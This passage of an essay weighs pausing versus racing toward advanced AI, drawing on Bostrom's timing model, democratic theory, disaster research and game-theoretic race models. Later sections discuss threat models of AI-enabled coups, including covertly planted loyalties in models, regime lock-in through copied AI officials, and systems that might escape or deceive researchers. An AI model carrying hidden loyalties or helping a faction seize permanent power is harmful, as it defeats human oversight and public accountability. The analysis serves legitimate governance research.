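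Deutsch is right about the zero, but correcting it need not reverse the answer. Suppose that waiting one period exposes the government to some chance of another disaster, also costing 600, which the new system would have prevented. Waiting and learning the truth is still better than deploying at once unless that chance exceeds about 7.5%. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over a whole century, and the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. At those rates, the risk added by a pause of a year or two would be far below 7.5%. Deutsch's objection is much stronger against a permanent halt, because the risks would keep adding up and people would have given up one way to reduce them.

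Option value also fits Deutsch's philosophy better than he might expect. He thinks people solve problems by creating knowledge, and option value depends entirely on what people will learn. Pausing while researchers find out how a system works could create more of the relevant knowledge than releasing it would.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle, taken strictly as a rule against risking grave harm, forbids both acting and abstaining, because both can carry that risk. Banning a genetically modified crop may prevent some unknown harm to health, but it may also leave people hungry. Sunstein thought people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

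This defeats precaution as a general rule, but option value gives definite advice because it compares the two choices. Both choices in the worked example have drawbacks, and the government waits because 81 is more than 30. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for irreversible harms, arguing in part that people should be willing to pay to keep their options open. It is still difficult to estimate the losses each choice could bring, and the losses from waiting may be very large.

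### The people who die during a delay

Nick Bostrom has made the strongest recent case that waiting also has irreversible consequences. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

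His simplest model gives these people 40 more years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom gives a formula for how long they should wait to maximise their expected years of life. It produces these delays:

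| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting loses lives without reducing the risk much, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a rate between these extremes. Bostrom's more elaborate models add people's preference for earlier benefits, their dislike of gambling with their lives, and safety tests whose results can change the launch date. In many of these cases, he still finds that a delay of months or a few years is best.

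Bostrom expects researchers to make especially fast progress once they can study the actual system they might deploy, so he advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the option-value argument, this is the right time to wait, provided the system is safe to study. If it can escape or deceive the researchers, as Yudkowsky fears, the dangerous step is building it, which happens before the pause.

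Under the formula, if safety research cuts the danger by 10% a year, the best time to launch superintelligence is as soon as the chance of it killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Most people would find that appalling, partly because they care about what happens after their own deaths. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicts that people will quote the surgery comparison to support acceleration while ignoring almost all the moral and practical problems that the calculation leaves out. Someone replying to the critic accepts that considering only existing people's interests isn't the correct view overall, but defends it as one part of a fuller view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

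Future generations make the largest difference to whether waiting is worthwhile. Human extinction would prevent every later life, while a few years' delay would prevent almost none of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who gives future people equal weight, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. His new paper doesn't refute that argument. But it does show that, if superintelligence could do what he expects, people who want a long delay are asking those now old or ill to bear much of the harm.

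### When delay cannot be undone

Deaths during a pause are irreversible. At the current rate, about 62 million people would die in a year, though nobody knows how many of those deaths AI could prevent or how soon. Even if the pause were a mistake, it would be a recoverable one, because the survivors could still decide it was wrong and end it. This difference from a failed launch favours waiting, but only while people remain able to end the pause.

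Bostrom describes several ways they might lose that ability. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it, because people may prefer to wait a little longer each time a planned launch date arrives. Enforcing a pause might also require powers of surveillance and control that a government later refuses to give up. In the worst case, its rule would become permanent, which would be the kind of unrecoverable mistake the pause was meant to prevent.

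Also, if people pause AI development too early and nothing happens, they may be unwilling to pause again when it matters. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly afterwards and people have less time to adapt.

Suppose the pause in the worked example might never end, and that a permanent pause is worth 0. If waiting is otherwise certain to reveal the truth, it remains the better choice as long as the chance of a permanent pause is below 63%. If waiting has only a 20% chance of revealing the truth, that limit falls to about 21%. A pause that is unlikely to reveal the truth therefore needs a much more reliable way to end. Governments could give it an expiry date, or say in advance which evidence would end it. An expiry date prevents a permanent pause but may arrive before anyone has learned enough. A test based on evidence avoids that problem, but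 people who always want more evidence can keep the pause going forever.

### Making safety set the pace

The physicist Michael Nielsen shares much of Deutsch's hope for technology but takes the danger of extinction seriously, and he looks for a position between acceleration and a halt. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he compares people who deny the danger to a cancer patient who chooses "optimism" and ignores the disease. He also thinks pessimists are unlikely to build a good future. He proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety and technical abilities together, where safety includes laws and institutions as well as the design of the machines.

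Nielsen explains when people can and can't rely on ordinary correction. After the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, suffered several crashes, airlines stopped buying it and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. The harm was immediate and obvious, and it fell on the industry's own customers. Ordinary correction did not work for chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers adopted in refrigerators because the ammonia they had used before sometimes leaked and killed people. The new chemicals were safer for refrigerator owners, but they damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand this. Customers had no reason to stop buying them, so governments had to act together.

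Nielsen expects AI companies to fix the faults that annoy their customers and to neglect dangers that fall on everyone else. Making a system follow instructions reliably also makes it more attractive to buyers, which can speed up development before anyone has dealt with the other dangers. He suggests imagining instead that progress in governance determines how fast companies can develop AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is one way to do this, because the regulator can raise the limit when she learns that the next step is safe enough.

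This seems better than a fixed pause, which may be too short or too long, or a race, which leaves no time to use what people learn. But it requires public agreement about the danger, which Nielsen thinks will be hard to get for AI because the evidence is unclear and some companies have an interest in casting doubt on it. He also accepts that some discoveries might allow a small group to cause a catastrophe that no defence could prevent. The only protection may be never to make those discoveries.

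## Are democracies better or worse at avoiding mistakes they cannot undo?

Popper's case for democracy is mostly about what happens after a mistake, when people who have been hurt complain and voters dismiss whoever was responsible. A country can be good at repairing mistakes and bad at preventing them, just as a town can have an excellent fire brigade and no building code. Only prevention helps against a mistake that cannot be undone, and it requires a government to hold back before anything has gone wrong.

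### The confidence trap

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, thinks that democracies are bad at preventing mistakes partly because they are good at repairing them. His 2013 book *The Confidence Trap*, which he summarised in a talk transcribed by the Carnegie Council (*The Confidence Trap*, 2013), covers seven crises between 1918 and 2008. He starts from Tocqueville's idea that democracies make more mistakes than other governments but also correct more. He argues that citizens who have seen their country survive wars and depressions conclude that it will survive the next crisis too. They put off dealing with public debt or climate change, and politicians take risks with a system they assume cannot break. Plattner (2014), in *Flirting with Disaster*, quotes the book's comparison with a game of chicken, which is harmless until it goes wrong and then turns "lethal".

 

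Runciman gave another reason for the delay in a conversation with the British MP Jesse Norman, summarised in the Institute for Government's *Big Thinkers*. He said that so many people in a democracy gain from talking up a crisis that the public can hardly tell real dangers from false alarms.

Runciman's first case is 1918. Russia had left the war, which was now roughly a fight between the western democracies and a German state run by its generals. Germany attacked in the spring, and people in the western capitals expected Paris to fall. Some blamed democracy itself. According to Runciman, writers such as the American journalist H. L. Mencken admired General Erich Ludendorff, who could simply make decisions while President Woodrow Wilson had to please voters, but Ludendorff had lost by the autumn.

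Runciman's explanation is that the democracies had made more mistakes but had not got stuck with them. Britain and France had both changed prime ministers during the war, and that spring they put their armies under a single French commander after resisting the idea for years. He argues that a democracy can try autocratic methods and then go back, while an autocracy that tries democracy cannot. But the habit of moving on also kept the winners from securing a lasting peace. The American Senate rejected Wilson's treaty, and Europe was at war again within twenty-one years. Runciman admits that his account is "slightly cartoonish", and American troops and the British blockade surely mattered as well.

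Bogdanor (2013), in *The Confidence Trap by David Runciman*, doubts Runciman's claim that democracies live with a permanent sense of crisis. He points out that Britain's trouble in the 1930s was that people felt no crisis when they should have. This example counts against Runciman's generalisation, but it is an even plainer case of a democracy failing at prevention.

The Nation's *Mistakes Get Made* is harsher, and objects mainly that Runciman writes about "democracy" as if it were a person making choices. Runciman treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a victory for democratic muddling, in which public opinion helped President Kennedy by making it believable that he could not back down. The reviewer replies that Kennedy and a few advisers made the decisions in secret and could only guess what the public wanted. The United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet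 Union, had backed an invasion of Cuba and had put missiles in Turkey. Kennedy then chose a televised confrontation over diplomacy. On this account, democratic institutions did little to end the danger, and democratic politics had helped create it, because Kennedy had made toughness towards the Soviets central to his foreign policy.

According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, it is hard to finish Runciman's *The Confidence Trap* feeling less confident in democracy. His choice of cases may explain this. He studied countries where democracy was already entrenched, and people survived each of their crises to write about it, so these recoveries cannot show that every crisis is survivable.

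Runciman does not rely on the pattern continuing. He says earlier crises mostly left time to adapt. With climate change, people may feel the effects fifteen years too late to act on them, and in the worst moments of the 2008 financial crisis governments had only hours. AI could combine the two problems if a fault went unnoticed for years and then did its damage within hours.

### What voters pay for

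*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests part of Runciman's historical argument with data from about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares federal disaster spending in each county with the vote there for the president's party, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion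 a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The next dollar of preparedness might prevent less damage than the $15 average, but it is still hard to defend spending about sixteen times as much on relief.

Despite their paper's title, Healy and Malhotra doubt that short-sightedness explains the result. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and relief had a similar effect whether it came in the last year or over three years. Voters responded instead to who received the money, rewarding payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief spent on collective needs like clearing debris.

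For AI, voters' failure to reward benefits that are shared or invisible is a worse problem than impatience would be. A politician can satisfy impatient voters by getting results early. But protection from an AI catastrophe covers everyone at once, comes with no payment to individuals, and if it works, voters can't see what it prevented.

### Disasters under different governments

Bad incentives in one democracy do not show that dictatorships do better. The economist Amartya Sen argued that free newspapers and elections prevent famines, because a government that faces voters cannot ignore reports of starvation. India has avoided major famine since independence, while tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. Sen also noted that India tolerated chronic hunger, which gets less news coverage. Famines also develop over months, which gives reporters time to raise the alarm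 before most of the deaths occur.

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. Death tolls were lower in more democratic countries and in those with less corruption and a stronger rule of law. In *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), Tol reviewed the later research and also concluded that democracy and good government reduce the harm.

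Those two advantages may depend on each other. Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, studied 125 countries, counting the people who needed urgent help in an average disaster. They scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy, including how equally its people share power, and from 0 to 10 for the quality of its institutions, meaning low corruption, respect for law and a competent civil service. After they allowed for income, population and the frequency of disasters, the effect of one more point of democracy depended on the second score:

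| Quality of institutions | Change in people affected for each extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% more |
| 4.4 | no change |
| 6 | about 15% fewer |
| 9 | about 38% fewer |

These percentages follow from the coefficients in their model. Ahlbom and Povitkina's explanation is that democracy lets people demand protection, but only a competent state can supply it. However, they found no such effect when they followed individual countries over time, perhaps because institutions change slowly. Their main data also leave out Singapore and some other well-run autocracies, the cases a defender of autocracy would most want to include.

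*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) estimates that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand in democracy, institutions and peace. The study used more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018 and tested its model on floods left out of the fitting. The estimate combines all three factors, and armed conflict was an especially strong predictor of deaths, so it does not isolate the effect of elections.

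Bangladesh is their example of success. It has built warning systems and shelters, and millions of people evacuated before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. But Ahlbom and Povitkina cite Bangladesh as a country with institutions so weak that more democracy was associated with more victims, and its government in 2020 had recently won an election that many observers thought was rigged. Cuba, a one-party state, also evacuates people efficiently before hurricanes. A government can evidently learn to protect people from a familiar danger without being very democratic.

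The comparison with AI fails because governments learn to handle familiar disasters by experiencing them. A cyclone killed about 10,000 people in the Indian state of Odisha in 1999. Odisha learned from that disaster, building shelters and improving its warnings. When another severe cyclone came in 2013, the state evacuated close to a million people, and a few dozen died. Nobody could prepare for an unrecoverable AI mistake that way.

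AI also differs from cyclones in that companies and governments want the systems that create the danger, so preventing a disaster may mean stopping powerful people from doing something profitable. Disaster studies can still show whether voters reward protection they cannot see and whether officials can deliver it. They provide much less evidence about whether a government would refuse a tempting technology that had not yet hurt anyone.

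### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that refusal of this kind had become a duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he argued that older moral theories dealt with actions whose effects were close at hand. Modern technology can change everybody's conditions of life far into the future, and nobody can reliably predict its effects.

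Jonas therefore proposed that when forecasts are uncertain and everything is at stake, people should give more weight to the forecast of disaster than to the forecast of great benefits. He argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and never risks everything on one of them, while technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. He also thought that people who freely chose the first step in developing a technology find it hard to refuse the next. Finally, he accepted that every action puts other people's interests at some risk, but held that nobody is entitled to gamble with the existence of humanity, because it is not theirs to stake. Jonas allowed that a leader might risk a nation's survival to save it from something worse, but not to improve it.

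The argument from option value depends on what people expect to learn by waiting, but Jonas's rule would apply even if they expected to learn nothing. The rule is open to Sunstein's objection when both choices could end in total disaster, but it is clear enough when the only benefit of one choice is greater wealth or convenience.

He then pointed out that restraint is politically difficult because it asks living people to give things up for people not yet born, who have no votes, while an elected government mainly represents present interests. Jonas thought a well-meaning and well-informed autocracy could impose unpopular sacrifices more easily, and he was willing to consider whether its leaders might have to deceive the public for a good cause. He was not enthusiastic about dictatorship, and he doubted that communist governments would show such restraint, since they too promised abundance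 through technology. Runciman partly agrees that autocracies have an advantage. He says they can act faster in the moment, but some of their quick decisions will be serious mistakes, which they will find harder to escape than a democracy would.

China tried something close to what Jonas described. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces how a group led by a missile scientist, Song Jian, used computer forecasts of disastrous population growth to persuade Chinese leaders to restrict births. From 1980 the government limited most urban couples to one child, sometimes enforcing the limit with forced abortion and sterilisation. It gave the bad forecast more weight and imposed a sacrifice that few elected governments could have. Births fell below the level needed to replace the population in the early 1990s, yet the government kept the limit until the end of 2015.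 Restraint can also be a mistake, and people living under the one-child policy could not vote to end it.

A ruler who wants to follow Jonas's rule needs honest reports, which the benevolent dictator in Popper's lecture could not get, and he has to keep wanting to follow the rule. In January 1917 Germany's military leaders pressed for submarine attacks on all ships around Britain, including neutral ones. The navy promised that Britain would have to make peace within five months. The chancellor feared the attacks would bring the United States into the war, but he gave way. The Kaiser approved the plan, and America declared war in April.

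A ruler who expects prison or death if he loses power has a further reason to gamble. If a cautious policy will ruin him anyway, a reckless one with a 10% chance of success is better for him, however bad failure would be for everyone else. Jonas held that nobody may gamble with what belongs to everyone. An autocrat is the person best placed to do so, and Jonas's argument includes no way to stop him.

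Elected leaders can also escape their checks. Kennedy's secret meetings in 1962 suggest this, and secrecy about nuclear near misses confirms it. Democracies therefore have an advantage only where other people learn of a gamble and can block it before it is taken.

### A hundred and one opinions

One democratic advantage that does not depend on repair is that many people judge a decision before anyone makes it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 when this helps. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each of *n* voters finds it with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

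Σ C(*n*, *k*) *r*^*k* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *r* is above one half, this chance approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If *r* is below one half, it approaches zero. The last column below assumes that voters are right 55% of the time but that, on half of all questions, everyone copies the same source:

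| Voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | 55%, but half the time all copy one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 59% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 77% |

When 101 people vote independently, a slight advantage for each voter gives the group a large advantage. In the last column, no number of voters could raise the result above 77.5%, because on questions where everyone copies the same source, a million people are no more accurate than one. If everyone copied the same source on every question, the whole gain would disappear.

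Voters judging an AI system would probably be closer to the last column than the first. Most would rely on a few news reports, many of them based on what the company had disclosed. Voters who asked the same AI models for advice would also share those models' errors. It isn't obvious that the average voter would be right more than half the time on a technical question about a new system.

The theorem is a better argument for disagreement among informed people, such as rival laboratories, academics and government testers who can examine a system separately. A dictator could also consult 101 experts, but if they fear contradicting him, they will all give him the same opinion.

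### Objecting before the harm

Public criticism can also stop a mistake without a vote. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed digging a harbour in northwestern Alaska with hydrogen bombs. The Inupiat people of Point Hope, who hunted nearby, objected. Biologists the commission had hired to study the area warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. Conservation groups spread the story, and in 1962 the commission shelved the plan. Two of the biologists lost their university jobs, so critics can be punished even in an open society.

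Critics stopped a planned nuclear explosion in Alaska by predicting that it would cause irreversible harm. In 1965 the Soviet Union used a nuclear explosion to create a reservoir at Chagan, in Kazakhstan, and the lake is still radioactive. These cases only suggest that democracies are better at avoiding such mistakes, since the United States had set off a similar explosion in Nevada in 1962 and spread fallout over several states. Still, unrecoverable mistakes have to be predicted because they can't be corrected afterward, and the critics in Alaska managed to do this. They knew about the plan in advance and could study the site themselves. People outside an AI company may not hear of a dangerous training run until it is over.

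### Who needs permission

Democracies also divide power, so several bodies have to agree before a government can act. Political scientists call each place where someone can block a decision a veto point. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis showed that existing policy generally becomes harder to change when more people or parties have to agree.

Suppose a court, a legislature and a president each approve a harmful proposal 30% of the time and a good one 80% of the time. If they judge independently and all three must agree, harmful proposals pass only 2.7% of the time. But good proposals pass only 51% of the time, so the same requirement would often block safety laws too. In 2009, for example, the American House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

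Veto points can prevent irreversible mistakes or make them harder to stop, depending on who needs permission to act. If a government wanted to hand control of its nuclear forces to an AI system, a legislature that could refuse would make the country safer. But a private company can usually build a more powerful model without anyone's permission. Every veto point then gives someone a chance to block or delay a government's attempt to stop the company, and an autocrat who wanted to stop it could act sooner.

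Lawmakers can reverse this by making the company ask first. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under American law the firm could begin selling after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept objecting until doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed some 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. West Germany was also a democracy, but it had no comparable requirement. The United States had one because an untested medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, and Congress passed the law the following year.

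## Does avoiding an unrecoverable mistake require democracies to get there first?

American law kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and West Germany's sale of the drug did Americans little harm. A country that holds back from building a dangerous AI system has less protection, because it may still suffer from the one its rival builds. The rival might lose control of its system, which would be as bad for everyone as if the first country had lost control of its own. Or the rival might keep control and use the system to rule everyone else permanently. A permanent dictatorship is also an unrecoverable mistake, so someone can be as cautious as Yudkowsky about AI accidents and still want democracies to build advanced AI first.

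### How past dictatorships ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer. It took military defeat to remove Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then their successors chose to govern differently. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Bad results were not the reason for these changes, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good by the time reforms began.

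Caplan thinks these successors lost faith partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind in technology and may become weak enough for other countries to overthrow. It could avoid this problem if it had a reliable way to pick loyal successors, or if there were no free countries left.

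In 2008 Caplan expected brain scans, genetic engineering or drugs that extended a dictator's life to solve the succession problem. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), explained how AI could solve it more directly. A regime could store its aims in an AI system that understood them in detail, did not age and could be copied exactly. It could then check its AI officials against the original and restore any whose aims had drifted, much as computers repair damaged data by comparing several copies. Engineers call this error correction, but here it would also reverse the kind of changes of mind that ended Stalinism. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it faced no serious outside threat.

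Caplan quotes George Orwell's *1984* on four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. The robot police that Aschenbrenner describes would suppress revolts. AI systems could replace the officers and civil servants who make up the middle group, and fixed aims would prevent a loss of confidence. Conquest would remain possible unless the regime were far ahead of everyone else. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be enough. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much better technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.

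All of this is speculation about systems that nobody has built. Caplan, admitting some guesswork, put the chance at 5% that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His conditional estimates are more useful. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

### Would a democratic winner stay democratic?

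Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so his 25% does not depend on a dictator uniting the world. He worries that the government might later turn totalitarian, with no free country outside to show that people could live better. A democracy that used superintelligence to control every other country would create the same danger, even if it meant well.

When Caplan previewed his chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), one reader warned that officials would ignore written limits on their power more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another replied that a carefully designed world federation would deprive a would-be despot of his usual excuse, a foreign enemy. The first reader has the better argument, because a ruler without foreign enemies can usually use domestic ones as the excuse.

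Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence, Americans included, will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitution will hold. In one encouraging precedent, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them. But atomic bombs are little use for governing a population, so a president who wanted to rule by force would still have needed many soldiers and police to cooperate.

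Coups often fail because the people needed to carry them out don't go along. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens blocked their way, many of the soldiers acted slowly and reluctantly, and within three hours legislators had got inside and voted to end martial law. Parliament later impeached Yoon, and the constitutional court removed him from office. South Korea's democracy corrected a potentially unrecoverable mistake that night, but it might not have done so if the troops had been machines that obeyed the president.

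In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They point out that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. AI could end that reliance in several ways. A leader might openly have AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty that outsiders would find hard to detect. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design.

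A race makes the last of these more likely. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take over the most advanced AI work and run it under heavy security. That would help keep Chinese spies out, but it would also give a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI in the world, with little oversight from Congress or reporters.

A democracy would probably still be less likely than a dictatorship to turn a victory into permanent rule. How much that is worth depends on what racing does to the other risks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that permanent dictatorship would follow half the time if China won and 10% of the time if America did, and that racing raises America's chance of winning from 60% to 80%. The chance of permanent dictatorship is then

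0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26% without racing

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% with it

Racing lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, so on these grounds it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 8 points to the risk of losing control of AI. If the secrecy of the race also raised the danger posed by an American victory from 10% to 15%, the benefit would shrink to 4 points. Someone who thinks AI accidents are very unlikely should find either benefit large enough to justify racing. Yudkowsky would think the risk of an accident far outweighed both.

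### Time to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner answers that a democracy with a long lead need not rush. If the United States is two years ahead, it can use some of that time to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power from improving AI to making it safe. If it is only two months ahead, he argues, it will be too afraid of losing to stop at all.

In Gan's scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety halves the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, a two-month lead spent this way would cut the danger by a little over a third, a six-month lead would cut it by about three quarters, and a two-year lead would make it roughly 300 times smaller. These are rough figures that depend on forecasters' guesses about how productive safety research is, but they support Aschenbrenner's view that a two-year lead is very different from a two-month one.

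But the leader has to use the time, and it has to have a lead in the first place. In test scores Willison listed in October 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American one. Companies may have stronger models they have not released, so the true gap could be wider. The gap still looks closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than his two years, which fits Caplan's doubt that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world.

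Companies in the leading country also compete with each other, and their closest competitors are often at home. An American company that stops for six months loses its customers to another American company long before China catches up. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

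Anthropic's reasoning is consistent with that of Aschenbrenner, who also thinks that only a clear leader is in a position to stop. But it means that in a close race no company uses its lead to pause, and that a company can sincerely support a pause by everyone while refusing to pause alone. Companies do sometimes hold back under pressure. OpenAI shelved a finished model in autumn 2026 after disappointing alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). However, a company can replace one model with another in a few months, so shelving one sets it back much less than giving up first place would.

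A government could make all its companies stop together, which is the best reason to think a country would use its lead well. The government would need the legal power to do this, and it would have to resist officials who wanted to use the time to get further ahead.

Aschenbrenner imagines that once America is sure to win, it will offer China a deal in which America leaves China alone and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China accepts rules on safety and the spread of weapons. He says this is how America dealt with nuclear weapons. The history doesn't support him very well. In 1946, when it alone had the bomb, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two rivals agreed to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when both had built thousands of them and neither had won.

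A rival that expects to lose the race also has reason to act before it loses. Aschenbrenner warns that countries will be tempted to disable one another's computing centres while they still can. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between America and China. It finds that, in a single round, each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. If that is right, a country that gets far enough ahead to feel safe may provoke an attack.

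### A danger that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2026) gives a simple argument that rivals might not slow down even if the race might kill them all.

In his model two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost *I*. With probability *s* the system is safe and the winner gains its full value *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two countries can expect:

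Winner: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

Loser: −(1 − *s*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because the winner's accident harms the loser just as much as the winner. The term therefore cancels when a country compares winning with losing, so winning is better whenever *sV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system costs 9 to deploy and has a 90% chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable the system must be for a country to prefer winning to losing, for the winner to gain from deploying it, and for the two countries together to gain.

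| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Better to win than to lose | Winner expects a gain | Both together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 77 | 143 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 677 | 1,343 |

If each side would lose 600 in a catastrophe, even the winner would be better off not deploying a system worth 50. Both countries will race to deploy it anyway, because each would rather take the gamble itself than have its rival take the same gamble and keep the prize. Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, since the number in the second column does not change.

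Tan contrasts the AI race, in which he argues that waiting protects nobody, with the nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive if the other side is also deterred, so a more destructive war gives both sides a stronger reason to wait.

The result is more troubling when each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose America thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and China's only 80%. Getting there first now has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe, here 0.1 × 600 = 60. This is so large compared with the other numbers that America would deploy even a worthless system if doing so stopped China from deploying its own. Because the premium grows with the harm, the people who fear a catastrophe most would race the hardest.

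The argument that democracies should get there first has this structure, since its premises are that AI is dangerous and that open societies will handle it more safely. That may be true, but if both countries believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both will hurry. Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because it would only convince everyone that *D* is large. It would speed the race up if they already distrusted their rivals.

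### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate. Accelerating makes a country more likely to win the race, but if either country accelerates, both face the added danger.

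Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Countries moving at the same pace have an equal chance, and one that accelerates alone wins 80% of the time. A country can then expect:

| Shared danger and own choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Danger costs 20, be careful | 50 | 0 |
| Danger costs 20, accelerate | 60 | 30 |
| Danger costs 60, be careful | 50 | −40 |
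| Danger costs 60, accelerate | 20 | −10 |

When the harm from the danger is 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 30 each, although both would have got 50 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises to be careful will not hold. When the harm is 60, a country whose rival is careful gets 50 by being careful too and only 20 by accelerating, so mutual care can last. This becomes possible once the harm exceeds 30, which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting the harm.

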